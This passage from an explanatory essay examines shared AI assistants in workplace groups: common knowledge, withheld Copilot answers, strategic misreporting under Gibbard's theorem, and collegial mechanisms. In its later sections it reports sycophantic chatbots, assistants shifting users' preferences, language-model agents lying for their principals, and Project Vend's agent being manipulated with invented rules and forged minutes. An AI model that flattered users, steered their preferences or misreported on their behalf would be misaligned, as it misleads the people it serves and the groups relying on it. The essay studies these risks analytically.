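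Direct messages can spread a fact just as widely without letting people rely on one another. The economist Michael Chwe models this with people who will join an effort only if enough others do. Suppose Ana, Ben, Chen and Dana are each willing to work the weekend before the launch if at least three of the four come in. They discuss it only in private chats: Ana with Ben, Ben with Chen, Chen with Dana, and Dana with Ana. Ana knows that Ben and Dana are willing, which makes three with herself, but she doesn't know about Chen. Ben hasn't heard from Dana, so if Chen had refused, Ben would know of only one other willing person and would stay at home. Ana can't rule this out, so she stays at home. The others reason the same way, and nobody comes in.

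Now suppose that Ana, Ben and Chen all talk to one another, and Dana talks only to Chen. There are still four links, but Ana, Ben and Chen each know that all three are willing, and that the other two know it too. They can come in without Dana. This works only if Ana knows that Ben and Chen have talked to each other. She can easily see that from the membership list of a shared channel, but not from three separate private chats.

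*Faulty Communication* extends Rubinstein's result to groups of three or more who meet publicly but never all at once. If Ana and Ben meet in the morning and Ben and Chen meet in the afternoon, each meeting is public to those present, but the whole team can't rely on what they discussed.

An assistant with a separate memory for each member can cause a similar problem. It may know that Ana is away on Monday and that Ben has a press deadline on Thursday, while neither knows about the other's conflict. If it recommends Wednesday without giving reasons, Ana can't tell whether Ben has a real constraint or the assistant has favoured him.

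### Withheld answers in Copilot

When Copilot bases an answer in a Teams group chat on restricted sources, the person who prompted it sees a preview and decides whether to keep the answer private or share it with the group. If they reject the preview, everyone in the chat sees a message that a response could not be shared at this time.

The group then knows that an answer exists and that someone withheld it, but not what it was. This can reveal a lot. Suppose Ana asks whether the tests support a Friday launch. Ben initially puts the chance of bad results at 20%, and he thinks Ana would reject the preview 60% of the time if the results were bad and 10% of the time if they were good. After a rejection, his probability of bad results is

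$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.6}{0.2 \times 0.6 + 0.8 \times 0.1} = 60\%.$$

The preview protects the text of the answer, but Ben's estimate has tripled. If he knows how the feature works, he can also infer that the answer used a source that someone in the chat can't open.

Dropping the message wouldn't help much, since the members would still see Ana's question with no answer below it. Ana can avoid the problem by first asking Copilot privately, where the group can't see the question, and then posting the answer if she likes it. But if everyone does this, the chat will contain mostly answers that suited whoever asked, and the others won't know how many questions they didn't see.

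The notice still stops Ben and Chen from assuming that Copilot found nothing, and it lets them ask Ana about the results directly. For a decision they share, that may be better than a system that hides the existence of the withheld answer.

### Shared notes and private questions in meetings

Microsoft disables Copilot as a shared participant in meeting chats, but offers two assistants in meetings. Each person's questions to Copilot, and its answers, are private to that person. The other assistant, Facilitator, takes notes and tracks the agenda. Microsoft compares it to an assistant sitting in the meeting, since everyone can see what anyone asks it and what it answers. People without a licence can't ask Facilitator anything, but they can read the exchanges and the notes.

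Suppose Ana arrives late and asks Copilot what the group decided. She catches up without interrupting anyone. But if Ben privately asks Copilot whether anyone objected to Wednesday, he may get an answer with a different emphasis. Ana and Ben would then leave with different accounts of the meeting without knowing it. If Ben asks Facilitator instead, everyone can see the answer, and Chen can correct it on the spot. But everyone can also see that Ben is unsure about Wednesday, so he may prefer not to ask.

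Facilitator's notes are closer to a public record, though they have gaps. As of January 2026, Facilitator took notes only on the parts of a meeting held in one selected language, so a discussion in a second language would be missing. All participants can edit the notes. If Ana reads "launch on Wednesday" and Ben later changes it to Friday, they share a document but have read different decisions. Adding a sensitivity label outside Teams can also make the file inaccessible within Teams. A team that relies on the notes for a decision should post the final wording and any later changes in one place where everyone will see them.

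### Information divided among the group

Sometimes each member has information that the others need. Psychologists study this with hidden-profile tasks, which Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced in 1985. The experimenters divide the facts so that each person's share points to the wrong option, while all the facts together point to the right one.

For example, suppose Ana, Ben and Chen all want whichever date will bring in more customers. All three know the same two reasons for Friday, and each privately knows a different reason for Wednesday. If the reasons are equally strong, all three prefer Friday, because each knows only one reason for Wednesday. But together they know three reasons for Wednesday and two for Friday. An assistant that relied only on their preferences would even classify Wednesday as dominated.

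To help, an assistant has to notice that information is missing, find out who has it and ask. Language models are worse at this than at using information they already have, as Yang and colleagues' scheduling test showed.

The review by Chen and colleagues describes workplace tasks in which an assistant works out which colleagues hold the relevant facts, contacts them and reports back to the person who asked. This may be enough if Ana only needs an answer. For a joint decision, it would leave Ana with all the facts while the rest of her group still had only their own. Sending everyone the full list privately would improve each person's judgement, but they wouldn't know that the others had changed their minds too. The assistant would have to put the facts where the whole group could see them.

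The assistant also has to decide which facts it may pass on. Chen and colleagues report that some assistants gave outside recipients more personal information than the task required, and that others carried information from one user's email or documents into tasks that involved other people. Ruzzetti and colleagues found that telling a model the whole group will read its answer does not reliably make it more careful.

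Facts can also reach people without anyone noticing. Chen and colleagues describe an application in which two users had separate sessions but shared a temporary data store that didn't distinguish between them. A shared voice assistant could reveal one person's sensitive remark when someone else asks a question later. Ben may then learn something about Ana without her knowing, so she can't correct it or object.

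Most of this evidence comes from direct tests or user studies. Of the 118 risk cases in the review, 94 rest on data from the study that reported them, and the other 24 on examples or argument. A test of divided information should count both leaks and correct decisions in the same conversation, as with privacy and usefulness on Muses-Bench.

Suppose Chen's reason for Wednesday is a confidential complaint from a customer. If the assistant posts the complaint, it breaks a confidence. If it says nothing, the group chooses Friday. If it announces that it knows a reason it can't share, Ana and Ben will start guessing, as they would after a rejected Copilot answer. The assistant would do better to tell Chen privately that the complaint could change the decision, and ask whether the others may see some version of it.

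## Whether people in a group act as rational principals

If the assistant asks Chen about the confidential complaint, it relies on Chen to answer honestly and to judge correctly how much the complaint matters. The formal models assume that people choose well for themselves, so their actions reflect what they want. Models that allow for strategy also assume that people will mislead the assistant whenever doing so gets them a better result.

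These assumptions can fail separately, with opposite effects. If Ben picks the wrong date by mistake, the assistant learns something false about him. If he could gain by lying but never thinks of it, the assistant learns the truth, and the group does better than the theory predicts.

### What Ben can gain by lying

Suppose the assistant asks the three colleagues to score each option privately from 0 to 10 and picks the option with the highest total. If everyone scores honestly, Wednesday beats Friday 19 to 17. But Ben wants Friday, so he gives Wednesday a 1 instead of a 6, and Friday wins 17 to 14.

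| Option | Ana | Ben's report | Chen | Reported total | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 10 | 1 | 4 | 15 | 15 |
| Wednesday | 7 | 1 | 6 | 14 | 19 |
| Friday | 2 | 10 | 5 | 17 | 17 |
| Postpone | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 6 |

The launch moves to Friday. Ben gains 4, Ana loses 5 and Chen loses 1.

The lie is risky because Ben has to guess the others' scores. If Chen had scored Monday as 7 instead of 4, Wednesday would still have won with honest scores, by 19 to 18. But Ben's lie would have made Monday the winner, which he values at 1, instead of Wednesday, which he values at 6. If these are the only two possibilities, lying improves Ben's expected result only if he thinks the probability that Chen's score is 4 is above 5/9.

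Ana's best scores depend on what she expects Ben to do. If she expects his lie, she can score Wednesday as 10 and Friday as 0, and Wednesday wins by 17 to 15. If he is honest, she has no need to exaggerate.

### Gibbard's theorem

In a straightforward mechanism, nobody has to guess like this. It is a decision procedure in which every participant always has a best action, whatever the others do. Allan Gibbard proved in 1978 that very few procedures have this property, even among those that use random draws. Fickinger and colleagues apply his theorem to assistants that learn from demonstrations, since a demonstration affects the outcome just as a ballot does. The theorem concerns actions that are best for a whole range of preferences, not only for an exact balance between options. With that condition, a straightforward procedure must be one of the following, or a random mixture of them:

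- a procedure with only two possible outcomes, such as a majority vote between Wednesday and Friday;
- a procedure in which one person chooses from a set of options or lotteries, as under strict priority.

The assistant could draw one colleague's name and follow that person's wishes, or draw two of the three dates and hold a majority vote between them. Both procedures are straightforward, but they have a drawback.

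| Procedure | Ana | Ben | Chen | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total, if everyone is honest | 7 | 6 | 6 | 19 |
| Follow a randomly drawn colleague | 6.3 | 5.7 | 5.0 | 17 |
| Majority vote between two randomly drawn dates | 5.3 | 7.3 | 5.7 | 18.3 |

All three colleagues expect less from drawing a name than they would get from a Wednesday launch.

### Computing the best lie

Fickinger and colleagues show that people can work out how to exploit a common method of learning from demonstrations, so the difficulty of exploiting it does not make it safe in practice. The assistant describes each demonstration by its features, such as the number of morning meetings in a week. It then finds the single set of goals that makes all the demonstrations together most likely, assuming that people choose well apart from random errors. When it acts on those goals, its behaviour has the same features,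 on average, as the demonstrations.

Suppose Ana schedules 2 morning meetings a week, Chen schedules 4, and Ben would like 6. If Ben is honest, the average is 4. To move it to 6, he should schedule $3 \times 6 - 2 - 4 = 12$. In general, person $i$ should give a demonstration with the features

$$N\phi_i^* - \sum_{j \neq i} \phi(\tau_j),$$

where $\phi_i^*$ describes what that person wants the assistant to do and $\phi(\tau_j)$ describes person $j$'s demonstration. If no possible demonstration has these features, the person should come as close as possible. Finding the closest one is a least-squares problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time, which means that the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

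In their earlier paper, Fickinger and colleagues tried a similar method with two simulated people on a 5 by 6 grid. The first person did best by being honest when the second valued one of the same features, but did better by taking a misleading route when the second valued only a feature the first didn't care about. People who want similar things therefore have less reason to mislead their shared assistant.

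Ben couldn't apply the formula to a language model in a group chat, because nobody can state exactly enough how its replies depend on what he writes. But he doesn't need the perfect lie. Even without mathematics, he could guess that he should exaggerate his differences from the others, as the formula implies.

### Making a lie expensive

If Ben schedules 12 morning meetings, he has to attend them. Fickinger and colleagues use such direct consequences to get round Gibbard's theorem. In what they call a collegial mechanism, person $i$ chooses a demonstration $\tau_i$ to maximise

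$$\beta R_i(\tau_i) + E[R_i(\tau_R)],$$

where $\tau_R$ is what the assistant does in response. The factor $\beta$ measures how much the person cares about the direct consequences of the demonstration, relative to the assistant's action.

Suppose all rewards are whole numbers from 0 to $M$. A dishonest choice gives up at least 1 point of direct reward, which costs at least $\beta$. The assistant's response can't improve by more than $M$ points. If $\beta$ is greater than $M$, lying never pays, whatever rule the assistant uses to combine the demonstrations. (Someone with two equal favourites may still choose between them tactically, but either choice is truthful.)

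This argument works for a single choice. Fickinger and colleagues define $M$ as the cap on the reward for one step, but over $T$ steps the assistant's response could improve by as much as $TM$. For the same argument to hold, $\beta$ must exceed $TM$, which is a much stronger condition for a long task.

Direct consequences can also reduce lying when $\beta$ is too small for this guarantee. Suppose three people each vote for one of three options, and a random draw settles ties. A voter has a reason to abandon their favourite only if the other two people each vote for a different one of the remaining options. An honest vote would then produce a three-way tie, while a vote for the voter's second choice would make it win. Switching benefits the voter if they prefer their second choice to a random draw from all three.

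This is true of Ben, who expects $17/3$ (about 5.7) from the draw if everyone votes for their favourite date, but can get 6 by voting for Wednesday. If each colleague also has to run a small trial launch on the date they vote for, and values it at $\beta$ times the real launch, Ben still gains $1/3$ through the result by voting for Wednesday, but loses $4\beta$ through the trial. He therefore votes honestly if $\beta$ is above $1/12$, whereas the general guarantee would require $\beta$ to be above 10.

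Fickinger and colleagues scale the utilities to add up to 1 and calculate what share of all possible preferences would ever give a voter a reason to switch. It is one third when votes have no direct consequences and one ninth when $\beta$ is 1. The same geometry gives

$$\frac{1}{3(1 + 2\beta)}$$

for any $\beta$. The share keeps falling but never reaches zero, because some voters are almost indifferent between their two favourites and lose very little by switching. This calculation counts all possible preferences equally, so it doesn't predict what share of real voters would have a reason to switch.

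Honest votes don't guarantee a good decision either. If the three colleagues vote honestly, a random draw picks the date. All three would have preferred Wednesday, which Ben's tactical vote would have produced.

In the earlier paper's "bandit" game, named after slot machines, choices have direct consequences because each person controls a robot for $T$ turns and receives their own reward for every action they choose. The robot sees the actions but not the rewards. It then treats each person's most frequent action as their vote and carries out the winning action once. To change their vote, a person must choose something other than their favourite in at least half of their turns. If rewards stay below $C$ and everyone's favourite beats their second choice by more than $\epsilon$, a person who does this loses more than $T\epsilon/2$ in reward and gains less than $C$ from the robot's final action.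 Lying therefore never increases a person's total reward if $T$ is greater than $2C/\epsilon$.

The three colleagues' utilities go up to 10, and their smallest gap is Chen's single point between Wednesday and Friday, so each colleague needs just over 20 turns. A product launch can't be repeated about 60 times, but the colleagues could try out different times for a short weekly meeting. The guarantee also assumes that the robot acts only once after these turns. If the assistant used the result to schedule the next 50 meetings, a successful lie could be worth 50 times as much, and each colleague would need more than 1,000 trial turns.

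### Which actions have consequences in a shared workspace

| What a group member does | Cost if it misrepresents what they want |
|---|---|
| Writes "Friday is essential" in the chat | Almost none |
| Ranks dates in a poll or adds a thumbs-up | Almost none |
| Claims that the whole team agrees | Some embarrassment, if anyone checks |
| Marks a free morning as busy | May miss a useful meeting |
| Accepts a weekly meeting at 8:00 | Has to attend it |
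| Drafts the plan for a Wednesday launch | Hours of work |

Most of what a group assistant reads resembles the first three rows. The assistant could give more weight to actions like the last three, but people aren't always sincere when they make a sacrifice. Chen, for example, may accept the 8:00 meeting because a manager is watching. The guarantee applies only if the person values the direct consequences of their own action in the same way as they value the assistant's later action, so that the honest choice is also the best one for its direct consequences alone.

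Ben could also book a venue for Friday, which would cost him money if the launch happened on another day but nothing extra if it happened on Friday. The booking would put pressure on the group and might change which date is best. Fickinger and colleagues rule out such cases by assuming that the consequences of a demonstration don't depend on what the assistant does next.

A designer can give people a reason not to exaggerate how much they care about a decision. In *Analyzing Privacy Dynamics within Groups using Gamified Auctions* (2025), people decided whether to share a photo that showed several of them. Each person voted and backed the vote with a bid, and the side with the higher total won. The game rewarded players both for getting their way and for saving their budget, so exaggerating a bid could reduce their reward. With equal budgets, richer members get no advantage, though people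 who care about few decisions can save up for them.

*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) presents a method for learning from the preferences of several groups that limits how much a group can gain by lying. Each group does best by naming its real favourite, but may still gain a bounded amount by misreporting the rest of its preferences. When colleagues are choosing a launch date, keeping the possible gain small may be enough protection, since they can punish a liar they catch.

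### When people choose badly

Even someone with no wish to mislead the assistant can make mistakes. Fickinger and colleagues' earlier paper includes a standard way of modelling them, often called noisy rationality, in which the probability that a person chooses option $a$ is

$$P(a) = \frac{e^{\lambda U(a)}}{\sum_b e^{\lambda U(b)}}.$$

$\lambda$ measures how reliably a person picks what they prefer. At 0, they choose at random, and when it is large, they almost always pick their favourite. With $\lambda = 0.5$, Ben would choose Friday 85% of the time, Wednesday 11.5%, postponing 2.6% and Monday 0.9%. In this model, people make small mistakes more often than large ones. After watching many choices, an assistant can recover the order of Ben's preferences despite his mistakes.

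The assistant can't recover the strength of Ben's preferences, because only the product $\lambda U$ affects the probabilities. Doubling his utilities and halving $\lambda$ leaves his behaviour unchanged. The assistant can't tell whether he is a careful person with mild preferences or a careless one with strong preferences. So even his mistakes don't solve the problem of comparing utilities.

People also make systematic mistakes. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in 2018 that a person's preferences can't be separated from their biases by observing behaviour alone. If Ben always picks Friday, for example, each row below explains his choice equally well.

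| What Ben wants | How he chooses |
|---|---|
| Friday most of all | He picks what he likes best |
| Anything but Friday | He picks what he likes least |
| Nothing in particular | He repeats whatever the team did last time |

More observations don't help, because each explanation can be adjusted to fit them. Armstrong and Mindermann also show that choosing the simplest explanation isn't enough, since absurd explanations can be about as simple as the sensible one. The assistant therefore needs some assumption about how people make mistakes that it can't get from their behaviour.

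The team may well have launched on Fridays out of habit, which is a more plausible explanation than Ben always picking what he likes least. The assistant could ask him. If he answers, "I only said Friday because we always do that", the assistant has learned something that his choices couldn't show. But it has to assume that he means it, and collegial mechanisms are designed to avoid relying on statements that people can easily fake. They rely on actions that require a sacrifice, which discourage lies but don't reveal mistakes.

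Shared biases cause more trouble for a group than random errors do. If the assistant opens the discussion by suggesting Friday, and each of the three colleagues scores it one point too high because it came first, Friday's total rises from 17 to 20 and beats Wednesday's. Independent errors of about one point would partly cancel and typically shift the total by only $\sqrt{3}$, or about 1.7. With $N$ people, the shared error in the total grows in proportion to $N$, and the random error in proportion to $\sqrt{N}$. The assistant should collect private scores before it suggests anything.

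### When the assistant changes what people want

The formal models give each person one fixed utility function. If the assistant can change people's preferences, it is no longer clear which utilities to add up. Suppose the assistant spends a month posting articles about burnout, and all three colleagues come to score postponing as 10. Postponing now totals 30, but under their original utilities it totals 6 and is the worst option on the list.

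An assistant that tries to maximize people's satisfaction afterwards would have a reason to persuade them to want whatever is easiest to provide. In 2024, Micah Carroll and colleagues studied this problem in a model where the assistant's actions can change people's preferences. They compared eight definitions of a well-behaved assistant and found that each either encouraged unwanted influence or made the assistant too cautious.

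A ban on all influence would go too far. If the assistant tells Ben that a rival is launching on Friday and he switches to Wednesday, he has the same aims and a better idea of how to achieve them. But the chat log may look the same if he switched because every summary put the case for Wednesday first.

People may not notice or object to such influence. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) found that people trusted a summary about equally whether it emphasised the harms or the benefits of a health topic. In *Are We On Track?* (2025), a study of meetings in which an AI reflected the group's goals back to participants, one participant welcomed the chance to "calibrate your thoughts on what actually the goals are". This may help a confused group, but an assistant that writes the summary also influences the goals it is supposed to serve.

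*Opportunities and Barriers for AI Feedback on Meeting Inclusion in Socioorganizational Teams* (2026) describes a field study of an agent that gave people feedback on how inclusive their meetings were. The agent's effect on participation wasn't statistically significant, but the sample was small, and participants gave examples of behaving differently.

Flattery could push colleagues further apart. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) analysed 10,022 conversations and found that a chatbot was more likely to raise a consideration if it favoured what the person was already inclined to choose. Suppose Ana prefers Monday and Ben prefers Friday, and each consults the assistant privately before a meeting. Each hears mainly reasons for their own choice and arrives more certain of it. The study's participants made their decisions alone, so the effect on a later group discussion is a guess.

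*Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) describes a test for moral sycophancy, a more direct version of this problem in which a model takes the user's side in a conflict, whichever side that is. Such a model would tell both Ana and Ben that they were in the right. Personal memory may make this worse. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) compared replies with and without each participant's two-week usage history, and found that including the history often increased sycophancy.

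In a shared chat, people can also influence one another, and they may say they agree when they don't. In an experiment in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), people answered moral questions aloud and on individual forms. In the group influenced by other people, 56.15% of the spoken answers differed sharply from the same participants' written ones. In the groups influenced by an AI, the figure was 2.6% when the AI gave reasons and 0.8% when it didn't. Participants conformed about as much to the AI that gave reasons as to other people.

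An assistant that reads only the public chat could therefore record a lot of agreement that people don't feel. If the assistant has swayed them, a private survey might not reveal its influence, because their private answers may have moved too. However, each participant in this experiment faced either people or an AI, whereas colleagues who share an assistant face both at once. The charity experiments by Parisi and colleagues come closer to that situation. In those experiments, a facilitator shifted some of the shares without increasing agreement.

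Simulated people are a poor substitute for such experiments. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) gave each model the answer that a real participant held before a group discussion, then had the models discuss it. Of the 45 human groups in which everyone spoke, 51.1% reached full agreement. The simulated groups did so in 85.2% or 95.6% of cases, depending on the model. A test with simulated colleagues could therefore make a group assistant look much better at building consensus than it is.

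### How often people mislead an assistant

People's incentives don't reliably predict whether they will report honestly. In *Experimental School Choice with Parents* (2026), parents received invented preferences over schools and submitted rankings that were used to assign places. Under deferred acceptance, where a false ranking can never help, only 26% of the 108 parents ranked the schools truthfully. The rates were 29% and 23% under two procedures without this guarantee, and the differences weren't statistically significant. Some earlier experiments found more honesty.

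People may also have their own agents report their preferences. In an exploratory analysis, *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) found that language-model agents that misreported under a manipulable procedure got better matches than they would have if everyone had been truthful. Even if Ben is too busy or too honest to work out a profitable lie, an agent instructed to get him the best date might lie for him.

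People may also try to influence meeting summaries. In *Manipulating the Meeting Notetaker*, Evron and Schneier (2025) argue that people will learn to tailor what they say to the software that writes the record. They suggest that a speaker can use phrases such as "key takeaway", repeat a point, keep it short, or make it early in the meeting. If Ben says "the key decision is Friday" before anyone has agreed, the software might wrongly list Friday as a decision. One sample summary in *Re-FRAME the Meeting Summarization SCOPE* (2025) lists "key decisions", so wording that imitates this category could plausibly help.

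Evron and Schneier cite research showing that models give too much weight to some positions and phrases, which supports their claim that the trick could work. They give no figures for how many people try it, and they say defences will come if the practice spreads. Fellow, a company that sells a notetaker, reports in *The State of AI Meeting Notetakers 2025* that 84% of users change how they speak when one is present. But it connects this to worries about confidentiality, and someone who says less because a machine is recording isn't trying to manipulate the summary.

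In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a Claude model ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. Employees persuaded it over Slack to give them numerous discount codes, and they got some items for free, including a tungsten cube. When an employee pointed out that nearly all the customers qualified for its staff discount, the model announced a plan to abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

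For the second phase, Anthropic used newer models and added another agent as the shop's chief executive. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the new agent approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and refunds tripled. Requiring the shop to check prices and delivery times before answering customers worked better. The staff also grew tired of pressing for deals, but many tried other tricks instead.

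One of these tricks worked in a staff vote on a name for the chief executive. Somebody claimed, without evidence, that their whole part of the organisation had voted for "Big Dawg", and the shop's agent believed it. After someone suggested changing the name to "Big Mihir", the agent announced that an employee named Mihir had become the actual chief executive. The person making the claim did not need to misreport their own preference, because they could invent other people's. An assistant can prevent this by counting only votes it receives from the voters themselves, which is easier than detecting a false preference.

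Nearly 70 reporters at The Wall Street Journal had similar success with a version of the shop. One exchanged more than 140 messages with it before it started giving things away. Another got every price cut to zero by citing an invented company rule. After Anthropic installed the improved version with a chief executive, the first reporter used forged board minutes to make everything free again. The shop lost more than \$1,000. Anthropic told the newspaper that the model had fewer guardrails than the models its customers use.

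These people were writing at work, mostly to an agent in a channel that their colleagues could read. Fickinger and colleagues had suggested that such a setting would discourage misbehaviour. Their example was Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that pranksters on Twitter taught to make racist remarks within a day of its release in 2016. They argued that this wouldn't have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts. Project Vend shows that using a work account isn't enough to prevent misbehaviour when colleagues find the trick funny and the employer wants people to try it.

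The shop's losses don't measure ordinary office behaviour. The staff and reporters were customers of a business meant to make a profit, so the agent wasn't supposed to serve them as principals. Many were looking for weaknesses, and Anthropic describes its own employees as "not entirely typical customers". Neither Anthropic nor the newspaper reports what share of the people with access tried to mislead the agent.

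In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and agents then bargained for them on Slack. One participant told his agent to bargain hard and start low. Another wanted to seem "nice and not a haggler" because the other traders were his coworkers. People who will keep working together may value their reputation more than a few dollars, and the formal model can account for this only if their utilities include reputation.

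Asking for aggressive bargaining also gained people little. Sellers who did so got about \$6 more per item, but nearly all of this came from the higher asking prices they had stated in their interviews. With those prices taken into account, the instruction had no statistically significant effect. Sellers might exaggerate their asking prices, but Anthropic can't tell which prices were exaggerated because it had no independent record of what each item was worth to its owner.

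Gibbard's theorem proves that almost any procedure a group would want to use gives people incentives to misreport. Neither the theorem nor the experiments with shops and school places show how often colleagues who share an assistant act on those incentives. A team could estimate this better by comparing two sets of private scores, one for a survey that can't affect the decision and one for the assistant that makes it. If Ben gives Wednesday a 6 in the survey and a 1 to the assistant an hour later, he has probably changed his score to influence the decision.
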